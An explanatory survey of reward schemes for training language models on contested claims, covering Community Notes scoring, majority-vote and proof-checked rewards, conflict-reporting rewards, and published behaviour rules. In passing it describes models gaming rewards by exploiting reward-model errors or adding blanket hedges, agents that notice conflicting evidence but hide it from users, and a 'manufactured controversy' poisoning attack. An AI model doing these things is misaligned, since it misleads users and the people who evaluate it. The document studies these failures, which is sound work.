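Community Notes is a fact-checking program that X (then Twitter) launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which makes copying within one political camp less of a problem.

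Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the scoring model. A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. A program then fits one formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + h + i + f × g

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- h is the rater's generosity, meaning how readily that person calls any note helpful.
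- f is the rater's viewpoint and g is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i is the note's intercept, the part of its appeal that the other terms don't explain.

The program finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It estimates viewpoints from who agrees with whom, using no data on anyone's politics.

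A note with an intercept of at least 0.4 gets the status "Helpful" and appears under the post. One with an intercept below −0.05 gets "Not Helpful", and any note in between gets "Needs More Ratings". X has since added to this system, but the basic structure is the same.

In an invented example, notes A and B are each rated by 80 left-leaning people (f = 1) and 20 right-leaning people (f = −1). The example sets μ to 0.3 and h to 0 for everyone, and it ignores the penalty for large values. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and nobody on the right does. On each side, 80% find note B helpful.

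| | Left average | Right average | Overall average | Slant (g) | Intercept (i) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Undecided |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Helpful |

For note A, the formula must satisfy 0.3 + i + g = 1 and 0.3 + i − g = 0, which gives i = 0.2 and g = 0.5. The intercept gives both sides equal weight here, even though the left has four times as many raters. A simple average would give the notes the same score.

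Notes can be undecided for different reasons. A note that half of each side finds helpful gets an intercept of 0.2, the same as note A, but its slant is 0. Other notes are undecided because hardly anyone has rated them. A developer who wanted to build a disputed class from this data would need the slant and the number of ratings as well as the status.

### How often raters reach a verdict

In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted 2,276,724 Community Notes on 1,502,486 posts between June 2021 and May 2026. Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2025 that X had never displayed the vast majority of the almost two million notes then in the public data, and that these remained in "Needs More Ratings", without a verdict.

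Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts on the platform received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours. A developer collecting training labels could wait for a verdict, so for that purpose notes that never get one are a bigger problem than notes that get one late.

Some evidence suggests that the verdicts are accurate. Zhang and colleagues used them to label posts on which contributors had written opposing notes. Three trained annotators checked 500 examples, and their majority view matched the label 94.2% of the time. But the labels require a verdict from raters on at least one note, so this result doesn't extend to posts where every note is undecided.

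The verdicts are also one-sided, because contributors can write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, but none of those notes in this data had the status "Helpful". Zhang and colleagues had to infer that a post was supported when the notes against it failed. In about a third of the conflicts they examined, contributors disagreed mainly about whether the post needed a note at all. A developer who treated these conflicts as factual disputes would put the wrong questions in the disputed class. Coordinated groups can also manipulate ratings, which can make a settled claim look disputed.

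### Raters who predict the verdict

In September 2022, X started scoring contributors on how often their ratings matched a note's final status. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to predict what other people will decide instead of judging the note themselves.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of this by running X's published code on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. After October 1, 2022, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the center. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after that date, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts received fewer notes than other posts after the change.

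This is a before-and-after comparison, and Elon Musk bought the company that same October, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole shift. If minority raters did start following the majority, notes would cross the threshold more easily and with less independent support, as with copying in the three-source example.

The researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and generosity. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. This weighting predicted new ratings better than X's method, but that does not show it is better at identifying accurate notes.

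### Training a model on the intercept

In June 2025, a group that included three members of X's Community Notes team proposed using these ratings to train language models. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes a note for a post.
2. A reward model predicts how people with various viewpoints would rate the note.
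3. A program calculates the note's expected intercept from those predictions.
4. The language model receives that intercept as its reward.

In the earlier example, note A would earn 0.2 and note B 0.5. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear.

The method needs no reference label, so a developer could use it on contested posts. However, it rewards acceptance, so a false note that both sides liked would earn as much reward as a true one. Li and colleagues warn that models could become very good at writing persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also expect a model that only maximizes the score to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest an extra reward for notes that try something new. A note on wine and the heart that describes both kinds of study might get good ratings from everyone, but so might a vague note that says only that experts disagree.

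Li and colleagues ran no experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested the method since. They also leave open how large the reward for novelty should be and how to combine it with the intercept.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but for a different method that bases rewards on citations. Tong, Li and colleagues trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then used it to reward another model for proposing promising research ideas. This method has no agreement threshold. A paper can collect many citations from one camp, or from critics, without persuading anyone on the other side.

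### Voting among a model's own answers

Developers can also apply an agreement rule without human raters. Under a majority-vote reward, a model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the reference label, even if it falls short of a majority. If five of eight responses to a mathematics problem give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the five responses that give 12 each earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

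The eight responses all come from one model and reflect whatever it has learned wrongly, so they are not independent sources. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win, as it would on a panel of people who mostly share a misconception. More responses show more accurately what the model tends to answer, but they add no information about whether it is right.

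The reward can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, because training penalizes each differing answer more heavily as agreement grows, even if that answer is correct. When five of eight responses agree, each of the five scores +0.77 and each of the other three scores −1.29 after the usual division by the group's standard deviation. When seven agree, each of the seven scores +0.38 and the remaining one scores −2.65.

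Even so, majority-vote rewards often improve a model. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, point out that much depends on whether the wrong answers are scattered or concentrated. Suppose the right answer is 15:

| Eight responses | Winning answer | Responses that get the reward they deserve |
|---|---|---|
| Three say 12, two say 15, and three give other wrong answers | 12 | 3 |
| Six say 12, two say 15 | 12 | 0 |

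The vote picks a wrong answer in both cases. In the scattered case, however, the three other wrong answers correctly earn 0, so part of the training signal is still accurate.

Mehrish and Vascon's alternative, CoRE, also uses the similarity of the responses' reasoning and the model's confidence in each response, so a correct minority answer can sometimes win. Across 42 combinations of models and test sets, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points over the untrained model, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. Its advantage over voting was largest, at up to 7.5 points, where the vote was contested. CoRE can still fail when a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

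### JURY-RL and proof as a second check

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, posted April 2026) uses a vote among model answers only to nominate an answer. It requires a formal proof before any response earns the full reward.

The model writes eight responses to a mathematics problem, and a program picks the most common answer. A second model translates the problem and that answer into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A third model checks that the translation is faithful, and a fourth makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, responses with the most common answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

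A failed attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the translation may have failed or the proof may have been too hard to find. Giving every response 0 would teach the model nothing from that problem. JURY-RL uses a fallback reward instead:

reward for the most common answer = −cα + cα²

reward for any other answer = α × (z − average z) + cα²

Here α is the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and c is a small constant, set to 0.01 in the experiments. For each response in the remaining minority group, z is the share of the group's other responses that gave the same answer.

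Suppose four responses give answer A, three give B and one gives C, and nobody can prove A. Then α is 0.5. Each B response agrees with two of the other three responses in the minority group, so its z is 2/3. The C response agrees with none of them, so its z is 0. The average z across the four minority responses is 0.5.

| Answer | Responses | Fallback reward | After dividing by the standard deviation |
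|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| B | 3 | +0.086 | +0.84 |
| C | 1 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The fallback barely changes the model's tendency to answer A. Its main effect is to encourage B, which is also unproven, because B was the most popular remaining answer.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge.

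| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof, or 0 for everyone | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with the answer key and kept more variety in the answers. Given several attempts at each mathematics problem, a model trained with JURY-RL was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points more likely to get at least one right than one trained with the answer key.

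The table's result for "Proof, or majority vote" is puzzling. This method rewards the most common answer whether or not there is a proof, so by the paper's formula its reward is the same as in a plain majority vote. Yet it scored 7 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B and 4 points lower on Qwen3-1.7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the harm of rewarding unproved answers, but plain voting rewards those too. Chance differences between training runs or some undescribed setting seem more likely. Either would make the much smaller average gap of 1.3 points between JURY-RL and giving every answer 0 hard to interpret.

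The proof requirement also lets some wrong answers through. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Lean checks the proof reliably, but the system can prove a mistranslated version of the problem. The system also failed to confirm 12% of the right answers, and those problems went to the fallback.

The checking is slow at first. With Qwen2.5-7B, a training step took about 100 seconds with an answer key and 300 seconds with JURY-RL. The checking takes less time as training continues, because the system stores the results and the model repeats many of its earlier answers.

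### Why wrong votes can still train a model

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers a more general explanation for why majority voting works. Each training step combines a large batch of problems, 256 in the main experiments, into one change to the parameters they all share. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to a problem came from that problem's own label, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

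A wrong label therefore does little harm unless other wrong labels push the model in the same direction. Unrelated errors mostly cancel out, so quadrupling the batch only doubles their combined effect, while it quadruples the effect that the right labels have in common. It also quadruples any effect that the wrong labels have in common.

The researchers tested this by measuring the direction in which each reward would change the model. A reward scored 1 if it pushed the model in the same direction as correct labels, 0 if it pushed in an unrelated direction, and below 0 if it pushed in the opposite direction. Majority voting scored about 1 on all five models they measured. For one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, they then corrupted the correct labels, either by flipping labels at random or by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

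| Share of labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores above 1 come from estimation error. Random wrong labels did not measurably harm the direction of training, but the same number of wrong labels reversed it when they followed a rule.

Training on votes produced a less accurate model than training on correct labels, even though the two rewards gave similar update directions at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each reward, then took the most common of 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. That answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct labels. Doubling the batch in an earlier comparison did not close the gap. Part of the reason may be that the voting errors from different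 steps pointed slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs were short and covered only one model.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. This is a serious problem for contested claims. If a model's training text leans towards the view that light drinking is healthy, the model will probably err in the same direction on questions about wine and the heart, beer and the heart, and alcohol and lifespan. Adding more such questions would not remove the bias.

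### What each threshold certifies

| | Community feedback (Li and colleagues) | Majority vote | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passing certifies | Acceptance across viewpoints | Self-consistency | A proof of the translated statement |
| Who assigns the label | Volunteer raters, imitated by a reward model | The model in training | The model nominates an answer and Lean checks the proof |
| Scale | A continuous intercept | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, or the fallback reward |
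| Threshold for "settled" | 0.4 to display a note, though the reward has no cutoff | More votes than any other answer | A proof that Lean accepts |
| Reward formula | The predicted intercept | 1 for matching the most common answer | 1 for matching a proved answer, otherwise the fallback |
| Disputed items | No separate treatment | No separate treatment | Unproved answers get the fallback |
| Revision of labels | X recalculates scores as ratings arrive | A new vote each time | None |

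Suppose a developer asks a model eight times whether a daily glass of wine protects the heart, and it answers yes six times and no twice. A majority vote makes "yes" the right answer, although the only evidence for it is the model's own leaning. On Community Notes, a note supporting either side would probably stay undecided if raters split by viewpoint, and X would not show it.

JURY-RL is meant for mathematics, and its fallback reward makes it unsuitable for questions like this one. Nobody can write a Lean proof about wine, so every group of responses would get the fallback reward. After division by the standard deviation, each "no" would score +1.73 and each "yes" −0.58. The signs would reverse once "no" became the more common answer, so training would keep pushing the model towards an even split between "yes" and "no", however strong the evidence was on either side.

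## Rewards for reporting conflicting evidence accurately

A developer can avoid choosing a side in a dispute by rewarding a model for describing the evidence accurately. *The Confidence Collision* (Phan, 2026) specifies such a reward, but nobody has built or tested the scheme. Ivan Phan is an independent author who wrote the paper with help from AI models.

### A reward that depends on the evidence

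Phan would add a training phase after the usual ones. The model reads a mixture of reliable, misleading and conflicting material, while the grader consults a separate set of trusted references. The reward depends on what those references contain:

- If trusted sources agree, the model earns reward for a correct answer with suitable confidence, which a proper scoring rule can measure.
- If they disagree, it earns reward for detecting the disagreement and for lowering its confidence accordingly, whichever side it leans towards. The exception is a dispute in which one side's evidence is clearly stronger.
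- If nothing resolves the question, it earns reward for abstaining or saying that the evidence is ambiguous.

The last two cases overlap, since a question that divides trusted sources is often unresolved. Phan also leaves open how much weight to give each source, how to treat sources that depend on each other, how much agreement makes a claim settled, and when to abstain.

These choices can reverse the reward. Suppose a search on whether a daily glass of wine protects the heart returns four documents. Documents 1 and 2 are news stories about the same study, which followed drinkers and found less heart disease among them. Documents 3 and 4 report separate genetic studies that found no benefit.

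| How the grader counts the documents | Weight against a benefit |
|---|---|
| Each document counts once | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| The two news stories count as one | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| The same, with genetic studies counting double | 4 of 5 (80%) |

At a 75% threshold, the question is disputed under the first two rules and settled under the third. A response reporting an even split would earn reward under the first rule and lose it under the third.

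Looking up references is slow, so Phan would check only a small, varying share of responses, perhaps 1–5%. Phan doesn't give penalty sizes, which matter because so few responses are checked. If a confident tone earns an extra 0.1 points from the ordinary judge on every response, and the program checks 2% of responses, the average penalty for unwarranted confidence on a checked response must exceed 5 points to outweigh that advantage.

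### Manufactured controversy

Phan's scheme gives people a way to make a model express doubt about a settled fact, an attack Phan calls manufactured controversy. For example, someone who wants to discredit a company's reported earnings could publish hundreds of articles with different figures. If the grader counted articles, the earnings would look disputed and the grader would reward the model for expressing uncertainty.

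The proposed defence is to count only disagreements among trusted sources with verifiable origins. The grader would discount sources that have neither a cryptographic signature nor an institution vouching for them. The model would still see planted articles during training, but it would lose reward for treating them as real disagreement.

This defence assumes that a source with a verified origin is more likely to be right. A signature only proves who published a claim, so an industry could fund a real institute to publish signed, misleading studies. The rule would also discount a correct finding from someone without institutional backing. Phan acknowledges that whoever chooses the trusted sources gains the power to decide which questions count as contested, and offers no solution.

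Phan would also reward a model for noticing when a document contradicts what it learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) shows mathematically that a symmetric measure of how far the document and the model's memory disagree gives no information about which is right. Resolving the conflict requires judging the document and the memory on separate evidence, and estimating how often retrieved documents are correct.

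### Learning to sound uncertain

The second risk is that the model learns to use cautious language on certain topics instead of learning to assess evidence. Phan proposes a "reverse collision test" to detect this. The researcher trains the model on a disputed topic, then supplies evidence that settles the dispute and checks whether the model becomes more confident.

Phan's example is an invented drug, ZR-7. Some studies report that the liver processes it, and others that the kidneys excrete it. A later study shows that the liver breaks the drug down and the kidneys then remove the products, so both findings are correct. A well-calibrated model should now give this explanation with confidence. A model that has only learned to hedge about ZR-7 will keep describing the question as disputed. A model might also cite the new study but still hedge too much.

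The test also needs topics that were never disputed, to check that the model is confident about them, and topics that are still disputed, to check that it is uncertain. Phan prefers invented topics, since a model may hedge about a real one only because its training text predates the answer.

A model that always adopts the conclusion of the latest study would also pass the ZR-7 test. Adding a weak new study that is described as settling a dispute but doesn't would help rule this out.

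Phan's other three experiments also compare models. One compares models trained with and without the new phase, another compares a conflict reward with an ordinary one, and the third compares training on curated material with training on deliberately misleading material. By Phan's criteria, the proposal fails if calibration on contested questions doesn't improve, if models express doubt based on the topic instead of the evidence, or if the gains disappear outside training.

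Models can also detect a conflict without telling the user. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of language models and agent software, which lets a model search and use other tools. In one set of tasks, the agents received two passages with contradictory answers. Some of the more accurate agents detected conflicts while working but gave wrong final answers without mentioning uncertainty. Telling agents to acknowledge uncertainty often made them do so more frequently, but also tended to lower their accuracy.

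A reward based on these measures would need care, because one of them doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings. Sun and colleagues include questions without conflicts when they score how well an agent notices conflicts, so an agent that sees conflict everywhere loses points. But they score whether the agent tells the user using only the conflict questions it got wrong, so an agent that added "I may be wrong" to every answer would get a perfect score.

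### Training models on conflicting documents

Two research groups have trained models on conflicting documents, using supervised examples instead of rewards. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, a revision of a paper first posted in December 2025, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement alone is no reason to abstain, because a suitably qualified answer is often possible. They taught four open models to work in three steps. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer. It then assigns the whole set to one of five categories: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, or misinformation. Finally, it writes an answer with citations, or declines if the evidence is insufficient.

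The categories come from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which reports how much knowing the category helps. On questions with conflicting opinions, a model scored 36.2 with an ordinary prompt and 87.9 when the prompt included the correct category. Two methods in which the model identified the category itself scored 69.8 and 73.3, but they lowered the score on questions without a conflict from 78.4 to 71.0 and 74.7, respectively.

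Mishra and colleagues trained models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others. The models improved most at deciding when to decline, with F1 scores of at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 afterwards. Their handling of each kind of conflict changed less. With the longest prompt, scores for following the right approach ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 before training and from 0.78 to 0.82 afterwards.

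That second measure would be hard to turn into a reward because it came from a panel of language models whose chance-corrected agreement with human reviewers was only 0.41. Mishra and colleagues therefore plan to base future rewards on signals that need no judge, such as whether the model named the correct category.

*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) shows what can go wrong when every training example has an answer. The researchers built three versions of each question's documents: one with the supporting evidence, one with that evidence plus misleading documents, and one with only the misleading documents. The correct response was the reference answer for the first two and "Insufficient information" for the third. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 863 test questions.

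| Training examples | Right when support is present | Answered without support |
|---|---|---|
| First two versions only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Third version only | 0% | 0% |
| First two, plus abstention examples with unrelated documents | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| All three versions | 66.1% | 0% |

The model needed examples of when to answer and when not to, using documents relevant to the same question. What it learned was still narrow, since it answered 83% of the time when the documents contained only part of the evidence needed.

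The method has a more basic limitation for disputed claims. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the model to find the reference answer despite conflicting documents, and gave no reward for reporting the conflict. A developer using this method on the wine question would first have to choose which side to treat as correct.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, introduced a measure in June 2026 of whether a long response overlooks conflicts in its sources. A language model splits the response into separate claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The first score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The second is the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a side:

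contradicting ÷ (supporting + contradicting)

Lower scores are better. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination and two describe people who shouldn't get a particular vaccine. Two documents support the claim "Everyone should get vaccinated" and two contradict it, so it scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. "Most people should get vaccinated, but some have medical reasons not to" scores 0 on both, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

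The labeling program correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93.5% of 2,293 test items. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

They then asked three models to write reports on 100 contentious topics. With a plain prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims had evidence on both sides. Detailed instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreements lowered that share by about one percentage point for two models and raised it by two points for Qwen3-32B.

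Telling a model which of its claims had conflicting evidence improved its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 84.9% of the time with ordinary search results and 89.0% after revising its answers with this feedback. With a prompt that only asked it to consider the evidence carefully, it was right 86.8% of the time. Three other models improved less.

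As a training reward, ConflictScore would have serious weaknesses. It counts every document equally, so copies and unreliable pages can make a settled claim look disputed. In one TruthfulQA case, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because most of the retrieved pages contradicted it. The first score also gives a perfect 0 to a claim that every document contradicts, because no document supports it.

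*ConflictRAG* (2026) combines four measures into one score, which it presents as a diagnostic, not a training reward. Answer correctness has the largest weight, at 0.35. Detecting conflicts and resolving them appropriately each have a weight of 0.25, and faithfulness to the sources has a weight of 0.15.

### Reinforcement learning with conflicting sources

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for recognizing whether documents contain enough evidence to answer a question. A response gets 0.5 for using the right format and 1 more for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more for quoting the right passage and giving the right answer. But the scheme has no option for evidence that is plentiful and contradictory.

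One published reinforcement learning run rewards accurate reporting of conflicting evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a reward based on up to six checks. A reward model reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and stops at the first check the answer fails. This gives a label from 1 to 7, and the reward is (label − 1)/6.

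They first examined 256 answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. A third relied on several pages that traced back to the same source, and another 12.5% ignored a conflict among the documents. A binary truth reward would have given all of these answers full marks.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues kept each question's documents fixed and trained Qwen3-8B only to write the answer. They used 2,624 questions and 200 training steps, with no reference answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled the answers the model gave to 512 questions before and after training.

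| Label | First failure | Reward | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no relevant citation | 0 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one source supports it | 0.17 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | The sources share one origin | 0.33 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | The answer misses a conflict | 0.50 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | It misstates a consensus, or doesn't say which source is on which side | 0.67 | 53 | 123 |
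| 6 | It weighs the two sides badly | 0.83 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | None | 1 | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of that improvement came from citations. Among answers that passed the first check, the average rose only from 3.9 to 4.3.

The evidence on conflicts is weaker. Before training, 161 answers reached the conflict check, and 39% of them missed a conflict. After training, 316 reached it, and 35% missed one. The two groups cover different questions, so this small difference may not be a real improvement. The number of answers labeled 7 doubled, but that label also covers questions on which the sources agree, so the published counts don't show how often the model reported a conflict correctly.

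The reward model may also be a weak point. It correctly labeled 83.9% of the examples in a separate test, and the model in training could learn to exploit its mistakes. Phan therefore wants the reward to come directly from trusted references. The reward also depends only on the retrieved documents, so an answer that accurately reports misleading documents can receive the full reward. Zhao, Hao and colleagues recommend combining it with a check for correctness, which again requires a reference answer.

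| | Phan | Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | Zhao, Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | Curators of trusted references | Existing dataset annotations | A trained reward model |
| Scale | Agreement, disagreement or no resolution | Sufficient or insufficient evidence | 1 to 7 |
| Threshold for "settled" | Left open | None | The reward model finds no conflict |
| Reward formula | Described without numbers | 0.5 for format, 1 for the right judgment, plus points for content | (label − 1)/6 |
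| Disputed items | Reward for detecting the conflict and lowering confidence | No separate treatment | Reward for reporting, attributing and weighing the conflict |
| Revision of labels | Curators update the references, with no schedule | None | A new judgment for each set of documents |

### Scoring three answers about wine

These measures can score the same answers differently, as in the example of the four documents on wine. The table gives both the reward from Zhao, Hao and colleagues and the first ConflictScore measure, assuming the judges apply the rules as written.

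| Answer | Reward (higher is better) | ConflictScore (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it protects the heart", citing documents 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "Studies disagree", citing documents 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Two genetic studies found no benefit. The reports of a benefit come from one study, and drinkers' other habits may explain its result", citing all four | 1 | Up to 1 |

The first answer fails the check for independent sources because both of its citations lead to the same study. If the reward model counted the two news stories as separate evidence, the answer would pass that check and then fail for missing the conflict. Its reward would then be higher, at 0.50.

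The second answer mentions the conflict but doesn't explain who found what. It still gets a perfect ConflictScore, because all four documents are consistent with the statement that studies disagree.

The third answer is the most useful, but ConflictScore could rate it as badly as the first. If the program separates "genetic studies found no benefit" from "one study found a benefit", it may mark each claim as contradicted by the documents that support the other. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why detailed instructions to attribute claims didn't reliably improve the scores in their tests.

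The reward from Zhao, Hao and colleagues ranks the three answers sensibly but gives the vague one a generous score. "Studies disagree" with two citations earns 0.67, while the trained model's answers averaged about 0.53 across the test questions. A model could therefore raise its reward by learning to use that phrase before it learns to explain a dispute. The number of answers with a label of 5 more than doubled during training, but the counts don't separate vague reports of conflict from misstatements of a consensus.

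## Rules on contested questions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government

Before a developer can reward a model for describing a dispute accurately, someone has to decide that there is a dispute. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all published rules that depend on this decision. The companies train their models to follow their rules, and federal agencies write the government's rules into contracts. None of the rules defines how much disagreement makes a question contested.

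A model can err by presenting an open question as settled or a settled question as open. The second error is called false balance, and an example is telling a user that scientists disagree about whether the Earth is flat.

Requiring more agreement among specialists before a model states a claim as fact lowers the risk of hiding a real dispute but raises the risk of false balance. Suppose 97% of specialists accept one claim and 85% accept another. With a 95% threshold, the model should state the first claim as fact and describe the second as disputed. With an 80% threshold, it should state both as facts. The 95% threshold creates false balance if the 15% who disagree with the second claim have no good evidence, and the 80% threshold hides a real dispute if they do.

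### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document asks Claude to be accurate on politically sensitive topics and to give several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

That phrase covers both conflicting evidence and differing values, although the two call for different answers. Anthropic doesn't specify how much agreement counts as consensus or whose agreement matters, so Claude has to decide during the conversation. It might treat the genetic studies of alcohol as decisive in one conversation and tell the user that wine doesn't protect the heart, then describe both kinds of study in another, and either response could comply with the constitution.

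Askell and colleagues discourage hedging every answer and consider excessive caution as real a risk as harmful or dishonest answers.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives more detailed instructions in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 18, 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

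In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) separates factual questions from moral ones. The model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, so the model should clearly say that slavery is wrong.

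The Model Spec says that when a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance and evidence can conflict. A popular documentary, for example, can make a claim more widely accepted without adding any evidence. The Model Spec doesn't explain how to combine the two, or whether acceptance is by specialists or by the public.

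The Model Spec also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should simply say yes. Few people would dispute that answer, but for a claim that most specialists accept and a serious minority rejects, the model would need a rule for deciding which opposing views are valid.

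OpenAI has in effect labeled one question "disputed" in advance and on its own authority. When a user asks a model whether it is conscious, the model should treat the matter as open, and either a confident yes or a confident no breaks the rule. OpenAI believes this reflects the current scientific consensus.

The Model Spec also ranks five outcomes for questions the model may be uncertain about. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The RLCR formula gives the same order, and both assume that an answer is either right or wrong. OpenAI's list of reasons for uncertainty includes gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information and questions with no definitive answer, but not conflicting studies. Under the Model Spec, the model should also avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks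 for them, so a model trained on graded labels would have to turn 30% into words such as "it might be".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only explicit instructions can override. For example, a business that builds a product on an OpenAI model can tell the model to oppose affirmative action, and users may not know about the instruction. The guidance on expressing uncertainty ranks lower, so the context of a conversation can change how the model applies it even without an explicit instruction.

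### The federal memorandum

The US government's rule applies to language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, then issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies how to carry out the order.

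The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Whether a model must acknowledge uncertainty about wine and the heart depends on which studies count as "reliable". It must if both the studies of drinkers and the genetic studies count, but it may not have to if only the genetic studies do. Vought doesn't define the word or say who should apply it.

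Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. None of these has to cover how the model handles contested questions.

The most relevant disclosure is optional. An agency that wants more detail can ask for the model's instructions on how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation", and for test scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

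### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, sets out a clause for AI contracts. The letter exempts management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

The letter's definitions repeat the duty to acknowledge uncertainty but drop the word "reliable". Read literally, they would let a single unreliable website make a settled question count as uncertain. The contract clause leaves out the duty and defines truth-seeking as a focus on "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

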